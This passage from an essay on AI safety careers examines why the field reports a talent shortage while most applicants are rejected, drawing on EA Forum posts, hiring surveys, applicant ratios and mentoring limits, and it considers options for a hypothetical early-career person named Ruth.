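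The summary of the summit also says that a lack of talent, not of funding, limits AI safety. That conclusion comes from attendees' memos, and the survey had no question about it.

### People or money

In November 2025, an adviser at 80,000 Hours who had spoken to about 1,400 people posted a list of shortages on the EA Forum. It included founders, grantmakers, technical research leads, "policy entrepreneurs" who get ideas adopted, people working on international cooperation, and support staff of all kinds. One reader agreed with the list but thought the real gap was in how funders allocate money. The reader wrote that funders routinely give a fellowship or training programme tens of millions of dollars, most of which goes on stipends and computing, and claimed to be able to build a team of 30 to 50 people working directly on advocacy, communications or possible disasters with $10 million.

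The adviser answered that funders have to choose between supporting many unproven groups and supporting the few they trust. Funders seem to give a new group one or two rounds of funding, then continue only if it has produced results. More patience might be better, but the adviser didn't think the current balance was obviously wrong.

I think employers and applicants are partly describing the same problem. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving expects to direct about $1 billion from its main funder to AI work in 2026. It adds that finding people to fill critical gaps takes far more staff time per dollar than its other ways of making grants. A short-staffed funder can check one large fellowship more easily than forty small advocacy groups, so a lack of grantmakers affects where the money goes. This explanation doesn't help applicants, who still can't take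 jobs that nobody has funded.

### A year of applications

The best-known account from the applicants' side is *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019). Its author had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight papers while studying. In twelve months, the author applied for 20 positions related to the long-term future, building the effective altruism movement or making grants, and got no offer. The hours listed for these applications total 298, or about seven and a half weeks of full-time work. The author guessed that finding and choosing positions would roughly double this. Four of the 20 employers paid for any of the time. Applying to a research programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute took 50 hours, and the author was rejected after a second work test.

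Another applicant replied with records from 2018 showing at least 101 hours spent on applications, a rejection from Open Philanthropy, and an offer from the same Oxford programme after 30 hours. Work tests predict performance poorly, so the different results may be weak evidence of which applicant would have done the job better.

The applicant who wrote the 2019 post found the rejections harder to take because the movement kept saying how badly it needed people, and now seemed to be saying, "we meant capable people. Not you." 80,000 Hours tried to explain the apparent contradiction in a post titled *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on…* Employers had valued recent hires, whom they had already found, trained and come to trust, which didn't mean they would value the next applicant as highly.

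A writer about to join 80,000 Hours responded that most people's best roles are outside explicitly effective altruist organisations. 80,000 Hours was most likely to hear about vacancies at those organisations, so its advice featured them too heavily. The writer also objected to the idea of a single list of careers that everybody should climb as high as possible. Each person has their own list of jobs they could get, and has no reason to feel ashamed that someone else's is different. This advice is sound and fits Melchin's experience of doing much better in the civil service, but it doesn't remove the disappointment of someone who wants to work on a risk that few outside employers address.

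### What the ratios mean

In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* (2025), Siobhan Ball described about 25 job applications since January. Most of the jobs had attracted 300 to 400 applicants, and one at Open Philanthropy had attracted more than 1,200. A staff member at 80,000 Hours said that five hiring rounds she had run drew between 91 and 137 applicants each.

If one of 350 applicants gets each job and all have an equal chance, someone who applies for 25 such jobs has about a 7% chance of getting any offer. One commenter thought that at least 800 of the 1,200 applications were automated or careless. If two-thirds of applications for all these jobs are like that, a serious applicant's chance rises to about 19%, but the average serious applicant would still most likely be rejected for all 25.

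Ball argued that many of these posts need only ordinary competence in marketing or fundraising, and that employers could save months by interviewing a few people from a shared list. Employers replied that a slightly worse hire can easily take up more than 60 extra hours of managers' time a year, and that hiring through contacts favours people who resemble the existing staff. Shared lists also miss many people. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), about half of the people employers eventually hired in its searches had never been in its database.

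A commenter from Animal Advocacy Careers offered evidence that some jobs are hard to fill. The organisation advertised 3,000 jobs from 2021 to 2024 and classed about 380 of them as high-impact. Employers had to repost 18% of the high-impact jobs, compared with 2.5% of the rest. However, the organisation used scarce skills as one of its criteria for calling a job high-impact, so part of the difference follows from the definition.

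The value of a long search depends on how much better the top candidate is than the runner-up. Rethink Priorities asked leaders how much money would make up for hiring the runner-up instead. The average was $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. To make up for leaving the post empty, they wanted $272,222 for a junior post and $1.45 million for a senior one. These estimates imply that the runner-up would provide about two-thirds of the top candidate's value. If Ruth took a junior job at one of these organisations, roughly a third of her apparent contribution would be additional to what the runner-up would have contributed, before counting what the runner-up did elsewhere.

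That third is probably too high, because the leaders had seen their first choices at work and could only imagine the others. A commenter on Ball's post pointed out that even the SAT, a long and carefully designed American admissions test, can't reliably identify the best student in a good group. The commenter added that an employer who repeated a hiring round with different tasks might well choose someone else. The leaders also found these questions hard, and their answers typically differed by a factor of a hundred or more.

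### How a shortage and mass rejection coexist

Beginners need someone to check their work, and employers can't find the people who could do this. Interviewees told MATS in 2025 that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring suffers, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need almost no supervision. Because they can't tolerate many mistakes, they rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust. A professor's letter counts for little because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

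Suppose a field has 30 senior researchers who can each supervise two juniors, and 50 of the resulting 60 junior posts are filled. If 600 people each apply for all ten vacancies, every vacancy receives 600 applications, although the field has only 60 applicants per vacancy, and 590 people don't get a post. The same employers have the money for 15 more senior researchers but can't find anyone suitable, so in a survey they would truthfully report a serious shortage of talent.

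| What changes | Junior vacancies | Applicants | Share who get a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 600 | 1.7% |
| Another 600 beginners apply | 10 | 1,200 | 0.8% |
| Funders offer more money for junior salaries | 10 | 600 | 1.7% |
| Employers find the 15 senior researchers | 40 | 600 | 6.7% |

Encouraging more beginners to apply adds applicants without easing the shortage of senior staff. Even filling every senior post would leave 560 people without a job. In the longer run, beginners who get jobs can become supervisors, but only if the field keeps enough of them and trains them well.

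Job adverts show a similar pattern. On 17 June 2026, AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 vacancies at eight AI safety organisations. About four were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. Only 11 adverts gave a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum was four years. Eight organisations are a small sample, and employers fill many senior posts without advertising them.

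Experience alone isn't enough either. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* describes accomplished managers who are rejected early because they know too little about AI safety. Employers want this knowledge partly because their priorities can be unusual. A chief operating officer who thinks the organisation has thirty years to build a reputation will set a different budget from colleagues who think it has five. Staff are also too busy to teach newcomers. But people can mostly show good judgement about AI safety only by working in the field, so experienced outsiders get stuck too. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 such professionals who were making substantial efforts to join, and concludes that the people the field had called for were now arriving.

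### Jobs other than research

Employers increasingly say they need people for roles other than research, though many newcomers picture themselves as researchers. In Qureshi's interview, Todd named operations and communications as major bottlenecks in 80,000 Hours' surveys. Operations covers hiring, accounts, offices and the other work of running an organisation. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) adds research managers, who help researchers plan and finish projects. Research managers need some familiarity with the research but often don't have to be good researchers, and former project managers or executive coaches can do the job well.

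The argument for these jobs is that they make other people more productive. A manager who makes ten researchers 15% more productive adds as much as one and a half researchers would, though a bad manager can waste the time of all ten. Growing organisations also need people in these jobs before they can take on more staff. 80,000 Hours knows of a nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 employees to about 80 within a year, so somebody has to recruit about 40 more people and decide whom they report to.

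Jobs outside research may also be less competitive. The notice for *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an online panel in May 2026, said that research jobs attract dozens of qualified applicants and other jobs often only a few. Those figures cover only qualified applicants, and a post can have hundreds of applicants but only a few whom the employer would consider. On the EA Forum, someone who had happily left research to help run a student AI safety organisation recommended such careers. Two readers asked for numbers on how competitive they were, and one suspected that they were at least as hard to enter as research because people without technical training could apply.

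*On revolutionary love in AI safety* (2026) reports that some of the audience at the May panel had just been rejected by the Generator Residency, a new three-month programme for generalists, and were frustrated to hear how urgently the field needed generalists. The programme's first group had 27 people, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. Kairos, one of the two organisations behind the programme, has raised $50 million for training and recruitment and argues that a lack of non-technical talent now limits the field's growth. Kairos is well placed to know, but like MATS and 80,000 Hours, it has a reason to see shortages that its own programmes could fill.

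A junior operations job in a small organisation could be a good start for a 23-year-old, especially one who likes making things work and would otherwise do research only because it has more prestige. But when employers say they need operations staff, they mostly mean experienced people. 80,000 Hours describes a top candidate as someone who has run operations while a staff grew from a handful to 30 or more. Ruth won't have that experience in 2027, whichever path she chooses.

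### Training for a future shortage

The survey results also go out of date while people train. In 2024, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* divided researchers into "Iterators", who run experiments within an established line of research, "Connectors", who come up with new lines of research, and "Amplifiers", who help others through management and communication. AI companies wanted experienced Iterators to work through a backlog of experiments. By late 2025, organisations still wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years because AI would do more of the experimental work.

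A reader asked MATS how well the 2024 report had held up and worried that the predicted jobs for Connectors and Amplifiers might never appear. The report's author had not formally checked, but thought the categories were still sound and the emphasis was changing. Even an accurate forecast can become wrong if hundreds of students read it and train for the same vacancy. This is less likely with skills that take years to learn, but employers' needs may also change in that time.

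Shorter preparation reduces this problem. The leaders in 80,000 Hours' 2025 survey thought one to three years of general policy experience was plenty to start making a difference in AI policy. Ruth would reach the lower end of that range when her fellowship ended in autumn 2028, about three years after the survey. If she took the PhD because employers now want research leads, she would finish about seven years after MATS's interviews and would probably still need a few years of work before she could lead a team.
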